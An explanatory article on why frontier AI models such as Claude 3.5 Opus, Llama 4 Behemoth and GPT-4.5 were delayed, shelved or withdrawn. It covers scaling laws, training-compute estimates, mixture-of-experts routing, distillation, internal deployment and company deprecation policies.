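# Frontier AI models delayed, shelved or withdrawn without explanation

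## What are the steps from training a model to withdrawing it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train these models, and most of the models go through roughly the same steps. The company does small test runs, then one long main training run, then further training to turn the result into a usable product. It tests and uses the model internally, announces it, often offers a limited preview, releases it generally, and eventually gives notice that it will switch the model off. But a company may also train or announce a model and never release it, release it much later than planned, or remove it within months, sometimes with little or no explanation.

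The best-known cases date from 2024 and 2025. In June 2024 Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year", but never did. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while still training it and, as researcher Glenn Lockwood notes in *Llama 4*, never released it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and, less than five months later, removed it from its API, through which developers pay to use its models.

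### Test runs and the scaling law

Full-size training runs cost too much for trial and error, so a developer trains many small models, fits a curve to their results and uses it to predict how a much larger model will perform, as Wolfe explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*. The curve is a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Prediction error, or "loss", measures how badly the model guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training.

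*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) established that this error falls along smooth power laws. Later that year *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) split the error into a part that shrinks with scale and an "irreducible" part that does not. The form that results is still in use, for instance in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025):

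error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. The constant a is the gap between a model's error and the floor at one unit of compute, and the exponent b determines how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, gives b as about 0.154 when developers divide compute between model size and data in the best proportion. The calculation below uses that exponent and sets both the floor and a to 1 for simplicity.

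| Compute | Error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | |
| 10 | 1.701 | 0.299 |
| 100 | 1.492 | 0.209 |
| 1,000 | 1.345 | 0.147 |

Each tenfold increase in compute closes about 30 per cent of the remaining gap. The third increase therefore gives about half the improvement of the first and takes a hundred times as much additional compute. Halving the gap takes about ninety times the compute. The exponent also depends on the formula used, and fits that leave out the floor give about 0.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

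The method can work very well within its range. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at partial results, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final error with high accuracy. But error is only a proxy for usefulness. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass a set of programming problems, and the model fell short of the prediction on the easiest group. The company added that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

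A large model can therefore disappoint its developer in two ways. The training run may end above the fitted curve because something went wrong in the data, code or settings. Or the model may land on the curve, but the improvement costs more than customers will pay for.

Almost none of this preparatory work is public, and it accounts for most of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only 9.6 per cent of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent, respectively, for Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The remainder covers experiments, synthetic data and basic research, as well as models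 that the companies trained and never released. Outsiders cannot divide it between those uses, so they cannot tell how much went to abandoned models.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Companies seldom publish its scale. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders instead look at the data centers. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI combined satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, with a third party's figures, and arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. These wide ranges suggest that outsiders can make only rough estimates of even a very large run.

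Post-training covers everything that turns the pretrained model into a product, including reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, as the raw and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. Developers now increasingly seek gains from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. A company can therefore improve its products for some time without a larger pretrained model, so the absence of one is weaker evidence of trouble than it would have been in 2023.

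### Mixture of experts and distillation

Before pretraining, the developer also chooses the model's structure, which largely determines its serving cost (what the company pays to run the model for users). A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a conventional "dense" model, every token passes through all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing function sends each token to only a few. The parameters that a token passes through are called the active parameters.

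According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. These are in one shared expert, one of 128 other experts, and the dense layers between the expert layers. The active count is the better guide to running cost. Meta's Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, about twice the total of Mistral Large 4, but it activates 288 billion per token, more than five times the 52 billion that Mistral (2026) lists for its model. Total size still matters because the whole model has to sit in memory. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) adds that mixture-of-experts models are harder to serve than dense ones, since the operator must keep any single expert from becoming a bottleneck.

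Distillation is the other way to get capability at a lower running cost. The developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, including answers it could not easily have learned to give from raw text. Meta did this with Maverick during pretraining, using Behemoth as the teacher. A company can therefore profit from a model that it never sells. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected it to become normal for companies to keep back their large base models and distil them into the cheaper models that customers use. The researcher's reasons were that the large models are uneconomical to serve and that rivals could distil them.

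### Inside the company

After training a model, developers test it and use it internally before release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. If Epoch AI's dates are right, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about five months after its main training run ended. A gap of half a year was therefore not unusual, at least for those two models.

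Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect a growing number of systems to stay internal, possibly for their whole service life. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that this wording may exclude many important cases. The 2026 paper uses "unreleased" only for models that outsiders cannot use, and counts a model as internally deployed when staff give it privileged work such as AI research or generating training data. The two categories overlap only in part. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), as revised in 2026, names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used internally before release. An unreleased model may be in daily use by staff or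 not in use at all.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has shelved an unreleased model or is using it internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that laws on frontier AI leave the line between exempt research and regulated deployment unclear, so a company may be able to run a model internally without any reporting duty. The evidence on future practice consists only of expectations. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth thought companies would release such models.

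### Announcement, preview and general release

A company can announce a model at any point, even before training ends, and the announcement commits it to less than readers tend to assume. When Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus, it gave only a year for its release. Meta published benchmark comparisons for Behemoth while it was still training, and in January 2026 *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) still listed it as previewed, alongside two smaller models that Meta had released.

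A preview gives some users access on provisional terms. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) offered that model as a "research preview" to developers and Pro subscribers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI warned the same day that it was still evaluating whether to keep the model in the API long term. General release removes the provisional terms and brings firmer commitments to give notice before withdrawal. From the preview onwards, outsiders can test the model and compare its quality with its price. If the company also publishes the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can download and keep a copy, so the company can no longer fully withdraw the model.

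### Deprecation and shutdown

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their procedures for retiring models. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a model becomes deprecated when the company announces its retirement, and it stops working on a stated shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and the company may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* uses similar terms and sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. An older version, the 2024 *Model Deprecations*, set six months' notice for most models and guaranteed availability for at least a year from launch. These are company policies, so the companies can shorten the notice periods.

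Ordinary model lifetimes vary widely. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, more than three years later. Mistral (2025) lists Mistral Large 3 as released on 2 December 2025, gives 31 October 2026 as its deprecation date and names a replacement. GPT-4.5 had a far shorter life. OpenAI announced on 14 April 2025, 46 days after releasing it, that it would shut the model down on 14 July.

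The notices include little about why models are retired. Anthropic attributes all its retirements to the need for capacity to run new models. It also notes that some cloud partners set their own schedules, so a model may be withdrawn from one platform but remain available on another.

### Delayed, shelved, withdrawn

A model is delayed when the company misses the release date that it gave or that the press reported as its plan, but later releases the model or still promises to. It is shelved when the company trains or announces it but does not release it. It is withdrawn when the company releases it and later removes it from some or all users. Withdrawal includes routine retirement, so the speed of a removal matters more than the fact of it. While a company stays silent, outsiders cannot tell a long delay from a cancellation, and a model that seemed shelved counts as delayed if the company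 eventually releases it.

A company may explain a decision fully, partly or not at all. It gives no explanation when it drops a date or a model without comment. A partial explanation names a cause but omits the facts outsiders would need to judge whether that cause was sufficient. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, for example, it mentioned balancing support for current capabilities against building future models, but didn't say how much computing capacity the model took up. A full explanation would describe the test result, cost or incident behind the decision in enough detail for outsiders to check that it accounts for what the company did.

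### Why forecasters care

Forecasters extrapolate from trends in models that the public has seen. Epoch AI finds, for example, that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Such a series omits large training runs whose models were never released, which creates survivorship bias. Leaving out a failed run makes progress look smoother than it was, whereas leaving out a strong model that the company kept for itself makes the frontier look less advanced than it is.

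Many forecasting questions have a related weakness, because they resolve only on what companies announce. A question on whether a company will "have" a model with some ability by a given date usually resolves on whether the company says it does. The outcome then depends on the wording. In April 2025 Meta announced Behemoth, a two-trillion-parameter model, but did not release it, so a question about announcing such a model would have resolved as yes and one about releasing it as no.

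## What happened to Claude 3.5 Opus?

In March 2024 Anthropic launched the Claude 3 family in three sizes. Haiku was the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most capable. By the end of October Anthropic had released 3.5 versions of Haiku and Sonnet. It never released a 3.5 version of Opus, although two published accounts agree that it finished training one. The accounts differ on how good the model was and why Anthropic didn't release it.

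### From the promise to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus on 20 June 2024, when it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same post, it reported that Sonnet, its mid-sized model, beat Claude 3 Opus on a wide range of evaluations and ran twice as fast. On an internal test of fixing bugs or adding features to existing code, the new Sonnet solved 64 per cent of the problems and Claude 3 Opus 38 per cent. Anthropic would therefore have to justify the price of a 3.5 Opus against a cheaper model that was already better than the old Opus.

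Four months later the promise disappeared from Anthropic's website. On 22 October the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2024), in *Wayback Machine*, compared the company's list of models with a copy the Internet Archive had saved on 8 October. The older page gave "Later this year" as the date for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus. The new one still gave that date for Haiku but no longer mentioned Opus. Willison thought Anthropic might have cancelled Opus or at least delayed it indefinitely. He guessed that the company's best model would be a Sonnet for a while, perhaps until Claude 4.

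Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same day. The launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), does not mention 3.5 Opus. The upgraded Sonnet had the same price and speed as the original, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 33.4 to 49.0 per cent. Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the new model, which later made it hard to tell which of the two its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing.

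On an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released on Monday 11 November, Amodei declined to give a date for 3.5 Opus but said that, "as far as we know", Anthropic still planned to have one, according to *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Asked why the gap between the two Opus models was so long, he listed the general steps in developing a model: months of pretraining on tens of thousands of chips, post-training that "often takes effort to get it right", tests with partners, safety tests, and making the model run efficiently for customers. He did not say which of these was delaying 3.5 Opus. He also said that only three months had passed since the first 3.5 Sonnet, when more than four had. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* contrasted the original plan for a 2024 release with Amodei's new timing of "at some point".

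Two days after the podcast, Bloomberg published an article that also appeared on NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Its reporters had asked Anthropic about the website, and a spokesperson said the company had removed the wording in a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked. When they asked whether 3.5 Opus would still come out that year, the spokesperson pointed them to the podcast.

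The marketing explanation only partly fits the page, because on 22 October Anthropic still listed Claude 3.5 Haiku, which customers could not yet use. Anthropic had published benchmark scores for Haiku that day, so the explanation holds only if published scores were enough for a model to be listed. That would mean Anthropic had no scores for 3.5 Opus that it was ready to publish, and the spokesperson did not say why.

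Claude 3.5 Opus had not been released by the end of 2024. According to Wikipedia's list of Claude versions, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude 4 on 22 May 2025. Claude 4 included Claude Opus 4, the first new Opus in more than 14 months. Until then, 3.5 Opus could reasonably have been called delayed. Once Opus 4 was out, it was effectively shelved. None of the company's statements described above announced a cancellation, so the date of the decision is unknown.

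### Two accounts of a finished model

Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic was having difficulty developing 3.5 Opus. Only one of them described the result, saying Anthropic found after training that the model did better on evaluations than the older Opus, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run. The article also described disappointments at OpenAI and Google, and the account of 3.5 Opus became part of a wider claim that scaling had stalled.

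Four weeks later SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, published nearly the opposite verdict. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well, with it scaling appropriately". They said Anthropic then used Opus, along with user data, to improve the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their account, Opus wrote training examples, known as synthetic data, and helped with reward modelling, in which one model scores another's answers and the scores steer reinforcement learning. They argued that selling Opus as well made no economic sense, because Sonnet had become much better and cost about as much to run as before.

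The method they describe is common. In rejection sampling, for example, a developer has a model write many solutions to a problem and keeps only those that pass a test or are accepted by a second model acting as judge. A better judge lets fewer bad answers through, so the smaller model learns from cleaner data. Anthropic has to run the large model only while preparing that data, not every time a customer asks a question.

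The October Sonnet's results are consistent with this account but do little to confirm it. Besides the jump on SWE-bench Verified, its score on a simulated airline customer-service task rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The overall gain was smaller. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* gives the model 133 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 130 for the June version. Anthropic could have achieved gains of that size through better data and more post-training, without a larger model. Amodei told Fridman that the improvement was "across the board" and mentioned both pretraining and post-training. He did not mention Opus, but his description doesn't rule out its use, because using a larger model to score answers would count as post-training.

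### Can both accounts be true?

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, argued in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) that SemiAnalysis had come closer to confirming Bloomberg's reporting than to refuting it. In both accounts, Anthropic trained the model and then decided not to release it. Lee thought the company could have been disappointed with Opus and still have used it to improve Sonnet.

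Lee also argued that if 3.5 Opus had been dramatically better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic would have released it at whatever price made it profitable. Its absence therefore suggests that the improvement was smaller. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had just begun to charge $200 a month for the strongest version of its o1 model, so some customers would evidently pay a lot for better results.

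This is a reasonable inference, though it assumes that Anthropic had chips to spare. A company with too few chips may turn down profitable customers for a large model because the same chips earn more running a small one. Bloomberg quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a similar constraint kept his company from shipping as many things in parallel as it wanted. If Anthropic was also short of chips, it could have used them for Sonnet even if 3.5 Opus was clearly better.

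A model can train well and still not be worth its price. Suppose 3.5 Opus had kept the old Opus price, five times Sonnet's, and used as many tokens per attempt as Sonnet. The October Sonnet solved 49 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, so if one attempt costs 1 unit, each solved problem costs about 2 units. An Opus that solved every problem would cost 5 units for each, about two and a half times as much. Only customers who badly needed solutions to the problems Sonnet failed on would have reason to pay for it. Opus would have compared better in June, when Sonnet solved only a third of the problems.

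Bloomberg's source compared 3.5 Opus with Claude 3 Opus, which even the June Sonnet had overtaken. 3.5 Opus could therefore have been much better than Claude 3 Opus but only slightly better than the Sonnet that customers were already using.

Bloomberg's account conflicts with SemiAnalysis's "scaling appropriately" if "as it should" refers to the performance a scaling law led Anthropic to expect. If it means good enough to justify the cost, the two accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's sentence mentions both size and cost, so either reading is possible.

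The two sources may also have had different measurements in mind. Scaling laws predict a model's error, while Bloomberg's source referred to evaluations, which test what the model can do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's error accurately but found some of its capabilities hard to predict. Opus could likewise have matched its predicted error and disappointed on evaluations, but neither account gives any scores.

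### What did Amodei deny?

In late January 2025 Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay about the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had alarmed investors. To show that DeepSeek's costs were not extraordinary, he disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that had cost "a few $10M's to train". He added that, despite rumours, Anthropic had not used a bigger or costlier model "in any way" to train it. The essay does not mention 3.5 Opus by name.

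The denial supported Amodei's argument about cost. If Sonnet had depended on a much larger model, a fair comparison with DeepSeek would have had to include some of that model's cost. He had a motive to deny it, but he was also in a position to know whether the denial was true.

Amodei's phrase "in any way" is broad enough to cover both synthetic data and reward modelling. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* read the sentence as rejecting the claim that Sonnet had learned from synthetic data written by unreleased models such as Opus 3.5. But SemiAnalysis made that claim only about the October Sonnet, and Amodei did not say which version he meant. Other details in the essay support different answers.

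| Detail in Amodei's essay | Which Sonnet it fits |
|---|---|
| Anthropic released it 15 months after GPT-4 | June; the October version came 19 months after |
| Anthropic trained it 9 to 12 months before the essay, so roughly from late January to late April 2024 | June; October only if he meant pretraining and Anthropic reused the June model's |
| It was still well ahead of DeepSeek's model, particularly at real-world coding | October, the version on sale when he wrote |
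| Rumours wrongly linked it to a larger model | October, if he had the SemiAnalysis article in mind |

*Anthropic CEO*, a commentary posted on Hugging Face, points out part of this mismatch. Amodei compared DeepSeek's model with a version of Sonnet seven to ten months older, but he praised the later version for coding. He seems to have treated the two as one model.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic did a new pretraining run for the October version. Amodei had told Fridman that a company can discover a better way to pretrain a model and quickly produce a new one of the same size and shape. He said this while explaining why the updated Sonnet was hard to name, which hints that Anthropic did. If so, the training dates in the essay cannot apply to the October version.

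Amodei's denial may also have been loosely worded. Claude 3 Opus was a larger and more expensive model, and Anthropic had it by March 2024, within the period that Amodei gave for Sonnet's training. Taken literally, his denial means that not even this model played any part in training Sonnet. Yet he had told Fridman that Anthropic sometimes reuses preference data (records of which of two answers is better) from old models when it trains new ones. He may have meant only that Sonnet was not distilled from a bigger model. Willison, who had seen the rumours, remembered them as being about distillation of this kind.

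Amodei probably meant to deny the SemiAnalysis claim. Anthropic sold both versions under the name he used, and a denial limited to the June version would not have addressed the best-known form of the rumour. But the dates he gave match the June version, so his statement is weaker evidence against SemiAnalysis than its wording suggests. If it also covers the October version, Patel and colleagues were wrong about how Anthropic used Opus, and their explanation for why it stayed unreleased loses its main support. If it covers only the June version, it is consistent with their account. In either case, Anthropic could have used 3.5 Opus to train later models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

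Amodei's essay is easier to reconcile with Bloomberg's report. He wrote that AI companies in general use some of their chips on bigger models that they have not finished or have had to attempt more than once. He did not connect this with Opus, but it shows that he regarded disappointing first attempts at large models as normal.

### What the sources could know

Willison's comparison of the two web pages is the only evidence in this case that anyone could check directly. It shows that Anthropic stopped advertising the model between 8 and 22 October, but not that the company had dropped its plans to release it. The timing is equally consistent with a decision to put Sonnet first and with a routine update of the page on launch day.

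Bloomberg's description of the model's performance comes from one anonymous person. Bloomberg does not say whether that person worked at Anthropic, saw the scores or heard about them from someone else. The description also covers the model at only one point in time, and the results could have improved if Anthropic continued post-training, as OpenAI was then doing with its own large model, Orion. Still, the description is specific, and Anthropic declined to comment beyond the explanation about its website.

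Patel and colleagues do not say how they learned that Opus had trained well. They present the claim as settled and dismiss contrary reports as "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. SemiAnalysis may have had good sources, but readers cannot tell what the firm was told from what it inferred. Dylan Patel, its founder, has since offered a similar theory about another Anthropic model. In August 2026 he suggested that the company had already trained Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026), which treated this as a rumour.

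Lee relied on published reports and prices. He inferred from Anthropic's behaviour that the model was probably not outstanding, so his judgement adds no first-hand evidence. The Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis accounts agree only that Anthropic finished training the model, and they may not be independent on that point because SemiAnalysis was responding to reports like Bloomberg's. Neither Anthropic's spokesperson nor Amodei confirmed that training had finished.

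None of these sources suggests that Anthropic held 3.5 Opus back because it was dangerous. In November 2024 Amodei told Fridman that he did not think models yet posed serious chemical, biological or nuclear risks. The safety explanation also fits badly with Anthropic's later release of Claude Opus 4 despite concerns about its risks. VentureBeat's *Time Magazine appears to accidentally publish embargoed story* describes an article that *Time* put online too early, just before that launch. The article focused on safety risks, including the possibility that the new model could help novices create biological weapons.

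Anthropic probably trained a 3.5 Opus that was better than Claude 3 Opus, but judged it not worth selling beside a much cheaper Sonnet. It is unclear whether the model also fell short of its scaling law, because the only evidence is one anonymous person's claim and one firm's conflicting, unsourced statement. The model's size, training compute, scores and the date training ended remain unpublished.

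It is also unknown whether any of the work went into Claude Opus 4. According to Wikipedia, Claude 4's training data runs to March 2025. According to both accounts, Anthropic finished 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, so Opus 4 cannot be the same model under a new name. Anthropic could still have trained the older model further, or used its outputs to train the new one.

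## How do large training runs fail, and is that what stopped Llama 4 Behemoth?

Only one anonymous person's remark suggests that Claude 3.5 Opus performed worse than it should have, but there is more evidence about Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta published the model's size and parts of its training method, two newspapers reported on its delays, and SemiAnalysis wrote a technical post-mortem. These sources agree that the model disappointed Meta, but they don't establish whether the training run went wrong or went as planned and produced too small an improvement.

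### From the preview to the end of testing

Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April 2025, the day it released the smaller Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Meta claimed in its announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, that an early version of the model, which has nearly two trillion parameters, beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a recap from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the same version trailed the reasoning models OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

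When Meta released Maverick in April, it described Behemoth as "still training". It had probably finished most of the pretraining by then, because it seems to have produced most of Maverick's distillation targets while pretraining Behemoth. Meta also reported that, in Behemoth's post-training, it had discarded 95 per cent of the example answers it would otherwise have trained on, compared with half for the smaller models, and had then run reinforcement learning at large scale. The work that remained in April was therefore mostly post-training.

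On 29 April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Behemoth was "coming up" and would be Meta's first model at roughly the frontier (*Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*). He said it was so large that Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to post-train it. He said the company was still working out how an average developer could use such a model, perhaps through smaller models distilled from it.

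The *Wall Street Journal* reported the delay on 15 May. According to Babu (2025), in *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports*, Meta first planned internally to release Behemoth in April, at its conference for AI developers, but moved the target to June and then to "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release. Dow Jones' fuller text, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), adds that staff feared the model would not live up to Meta's public claims. Unnamed sources blamed "training challenges", and Meta declined to comment. Fortune's Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so the release was late only against the internal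 targets reported in the press.

In June Meta announced a superintelligence lab whose leaders included Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, who became Meta's chief AI officer. On 14 July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance, according to AIM's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* Teams had stopped testing the model after Meta announced the lab. The week before the report, Wang and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model (one whose weights Meta would not publish), according to a passage the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted from the report. The discussions were preliminary, and any change needed Zuckerberg's approval, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* (2025).

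Meta has not released Behemoth. The press reports date the end of testing to June or early July 2025, but they do not say whether or when Zuckerberg formally cancelled the model.

### How large was the run?

Meta did not publish Behemoth's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it. Dwarkesh Patel explains the usual formula in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, which he posted in May 2026. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is six operations per parameter per token, and in a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count, of which Behemoth has 288 billion:

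6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The 30 trillion tokens are the least certain input. Meta gave "more than 30 trillion" as the size of its overall training mixture, in a passage about Behemoth. The independent survey also called *The Llama 4 Herd* warns against confusing this figure with the counts Meta published for the smaller models, about 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. SemiAnalysis thought Behemoth needed three to four times the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3's largest model. (The firm's phrase was "3-4x order of magnitude larger", but a literal reading would give an impossible number of tokens.)

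Meta also disclosed that it trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips and achieved 390 trillion operations per second on each. Dividing the total compute by the chips' combined speed gives the minimum length of the run.

| Tokens assumed | Compute | Days on 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion (as for Maverick) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35 |
| 30 trillion (Meta's mixture) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 48 |
| 40 trillion (as for Scout) | 6.9 × 10^25 | 64 |
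| 60 trillion (SemiAnalysis, upper end) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 96 |

All four durations are plausible, so the hardware figures support the estimate without narrowing it much. The formula leaves out post-training, which for Behemoth included a large amount of reinforcement learning.

Behemoth's training run was modest by 2025 standards. At 30 trillion tokens, it used about 40 per cent more compute than the same formula gives for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. It took about 1.5 million chip-days, compared with 3.6 to 16.5 million for GPT-4.5, based on Epoch AI's ranges.

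Under the first section's scaling law, with an exponent of 0.154, 40 per cent more compute closes only about 5 per cent of the remaining gap between a model's error and the floor. Mixture-of-experts models usually get more out of each operation than dense ones, but if the design also tripled Behemoth's effective compute, the improvement would still be only about 20 per cent of the gap. The comparison is rough because the two models used different data, but it means that staff could have doubted whether Behemoth was much better than its predecessor even if nothing had gone wrong in training.

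### Chunked attention

SemiAnalysis published its post-mortem, *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), on 11 July, three days before the *New York Times* report. The post-mortem described Behemoth as a "failed run" and gave four main causes. The first concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it.

In standard attention, every token draws on all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Meta wanted Llama 4 to handle very long texts and advertised a limit of ten million tokens for Scout. According to Patel and colleagues, it therefore used chunked attention in Behemoth, which cuts the text into fixed blocks and lets each token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. Splitting a text into ten equal blocks reduces the work to about a tenth.

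The weakness is at the boundaries between blocks. Suppose each block holds four tokens. Token 4 can draw on tokens 1 to 3, but token 5 starts a new block and can't draw on any earlier token. With the more common sliding window, which moves forward one token at a time, token 5 could still draw on tokens 2 to 4. Behemoth also had some layers with ordinary attention, but SemiAnalysis considered them insufficient. A chain of reasoning longer than one block would lose much of its connection to its earlier steps. The firm believed Meta missed the problem partly because it lacked proper tests on long texts.

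This would explain why Meta struggled to make Behemoth reason better. It explains poor results on short questions less well, because those fit inside one block. According to DeepLearning.AI's recap, Reddit users complained that Scout got worse beyond 32,000 tokens. But Scout is a different model, and SemiAnalysis thought the smaller models had avoided some of Behemoth's design faults.

### Expert-choice routing

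The second proposed cause is how Behemoth's router assigned tokens to experts. Most developers use token-choice routing, in which each token goes to the expert or experts that score highest for it. Some experts then receive far more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the less popular experts sit partly idle. In 2022, Google introduced expert-choice routing, which gives every expert the same quota of tokens and fills it with the tokens that score highest for that expert. The quota is the total number of tokens times the intended average number of experts per token, divided by the number of experts.

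This balances the work but lets later tokens affect earlier ones. For example, with six tokens, two experts (A and B) and an average of one expert per token, each expert's quota is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 tokens. The scores below are invented.

| Token | Scores for A and B | Expert | Scores after token 6 changes | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | A | 0.9, 0.1 | A |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | A | 0.6, 0.4 | B |
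| 3 | 0.2, 0.8 | B | 0.2, 0.8 | B |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.3 | A | 0.7, 0.3 | A |
| 5 | 0.1, 0.9 | B | 0.1, 0.9 | B |
| 6 | 0.3, 0.7 | B | 0.8, 0.2 | A |

Only token 6 is different in the second case. It now scores higher for A than token 2 does, so it takes token 2's place in A's quota, and token 2 goes to B. Under token-choice routing, token 2 would have stayed with A in both cases, though in the second case A would have had four tokens and B only two.

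A model that is writing an answer produces token 2 before token 6 exists, so it can't route token 2 this way. During training the whole text is available at once, and the routing of early tokens carries information about later ones. If token 3 had changed instead of token 6, token 2 would also have moved to B. The model has to predict token 3 from tokens 1 and 2, so the routing can leak part of the answer. Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he did not fully understand why such a small deviation does so much harm. One plausible reason is that a model trained with this routing comes to rely on the leak, so it does better in training than in use.

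The method also causes trouble when customers use the model. In SemiAnalysis's example, a training step processes 16 texts of about 8,000 tokens, so each expert picks its quota from roughly 128,000 tokens. When the model answers 16 users, each expert has only 16 new tokens to choose from at each step. Developers therefore usually finish training with token-choice routing. SemiAnalysis wrote that Meta made this switch partway through Behemoth's run, and that the result was meaningfully worse than a model trained with token-choice routing from the start.

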